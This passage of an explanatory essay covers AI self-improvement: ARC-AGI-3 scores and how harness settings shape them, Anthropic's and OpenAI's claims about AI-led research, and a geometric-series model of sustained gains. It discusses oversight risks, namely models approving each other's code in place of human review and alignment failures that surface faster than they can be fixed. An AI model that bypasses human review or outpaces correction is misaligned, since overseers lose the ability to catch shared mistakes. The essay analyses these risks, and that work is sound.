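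People again supplied the list of faults. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no test because they are new, or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to write one. Without a test, an agent has nothing to optimise. Before 2022, KataGo's developers likewise had no reason to add ring traps to its training, because no one had found the problem.

### From 0.50% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3

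Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games show how fast a large gap can close. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% in March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. All five results come from ARC Prize's standard harness, so they are a fair comparison of models.

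GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, and many news reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own coverage made this mistake. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness matters so much. OpenAI's researchers read GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and noticed that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model could see brief notes about recent moves, but had to work out the game afresh each time. The researchers changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra with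 a harness that does the same:

| Model and games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both rows use each model's highest reasoning setting. The two sets of games differ, but the semi-private ones seem to be harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on them. Even so, GPT-6 Astra scored higher on the semi-private games without the extra memory than GPT-5.6 Sol did on the public games with it. The model itself must therefore have improved a great deal, although part of the earlier models' apparent reasoning gap arose because the software made them forget.

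ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer moves than AI, even if AI learned to finish the games. With the second harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels. It tracked each game in its own compact, algebra-like notation, which recorded where objects were and what each control did.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the new model to work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Those areas cover almost all of the work of building a language model, so the list doesn't show which changes closed the gap. Better general reasoning could have closed it, and so could practice on similar games, which a company could have chosen with or without help from AI.

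The rise is not evidence that a model repaired itself. The 0.50% and 62.7% scores come from rival companies' models, and Opus 4.6 is no better at the games than it was in March. OpenAI's models improved by about the same amount, from 0.4%, but no published account shows one of them noticing its failure at the games and creating training to fix it. In the one part of this that OpenAI has explained in detail, people read the attempts, found the cause and changed the settings.

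Whoever closed this reasoning gap, a safety plan from March that relied on models being unable to work out unfamiliar rules would have been out of date by September. ARC Prize warns, however, that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and it does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

GPT-6 Astra went from failure to near-perfection at one kind of problem, but its other abilities did not improve at the same pace. The Next Web reports that it at first scored the same as its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. It was better at long professional tasks but worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Artificial Analysis soon moved to a harder version of the index, on which GPT-6 Astra shared the lead.

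### What developers report about their own research

The studies so far cover tasks that researchers set up for the purpose, but developers have also published figures for their everyday work. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large pieces of work under close direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

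In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, the level at which an AI would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. The company reported these figures about a model it sells, and outsiders can't yet check them. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its staff.

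Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. But people have to supervise that work, which lowers the speedup, and Claude speeds up some of the other work, which raises it. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress.

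One reason is that the slowest step limits the rest. Anthropic said in June that Claude was writing 80% of its code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people's capacity to review it had become the constraint. The company could remove this limit by letting models approve each other's changes, but it would then lose one of the main chances for a person to notice a mistake that the models share.

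A low estimate of acceleration isn't entirely reassuring either. METR examined an Anthropic risk report from February in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It says that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys about how much AI helps, and it criticises the report's argument for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

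OpenAI made a comparable claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI's next target is a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*.

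Outside evidence suggests that judgement is a bigger obstacle than engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to measure how often agents fail, and authors might judge other answers to their own questions harshly. But the result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' study, where agents did well because someone had already chosen the problem and built good tests for it.

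### Whether improvement sustains itself

AI can speed up AI research without starting a process that keeps itself going. Suppose a new model makes researchers 10% more productive, and the extra research leads to a further gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. If each gain is a fixed fraction *r* of the one before, and the first gain is *g*, the gains add up to:

g / (1 − r)

With *g* at 10% and *r* at one half, the gains add up to 20%. AI would have helped to improve AI repeatedly, but the gains from this source would shrink toward zero. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains don't shrink, and they continue until something else runs short, such as computing power or data. Forethought's forecast of an explosion depends on *r* staying high even as research gets harder.

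The developers' figures measure how much work AI does, but *r* depends on how much that work improves the next model's ability to do research, so none of the figures gives a value for *r*. Companies also keep adding chips, staff and data, and any of these could explain why next year's model is better. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the available evidence was not enough to measure or forecast automated AI research. Almost all of that evidence came from what companies chose to release. CSET also warned that an intelligence explosion might be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

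Self-improvement could also advance faster in some areas than in others. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and the tests were ready. They expect harder alignment failures to appear only when a model works for days at a time, so each attempted fix would take much longer to test. Coding skill can be tested more quickly. A model could therefore close gaps in its abilities faster than anyone could find and fix its bad behaviour, even if its developers wanted both. During one week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power, and about 12% of the part that AI was directing. Those shares may understate the effort, since some safety research needs a lot of people's time and little computing.
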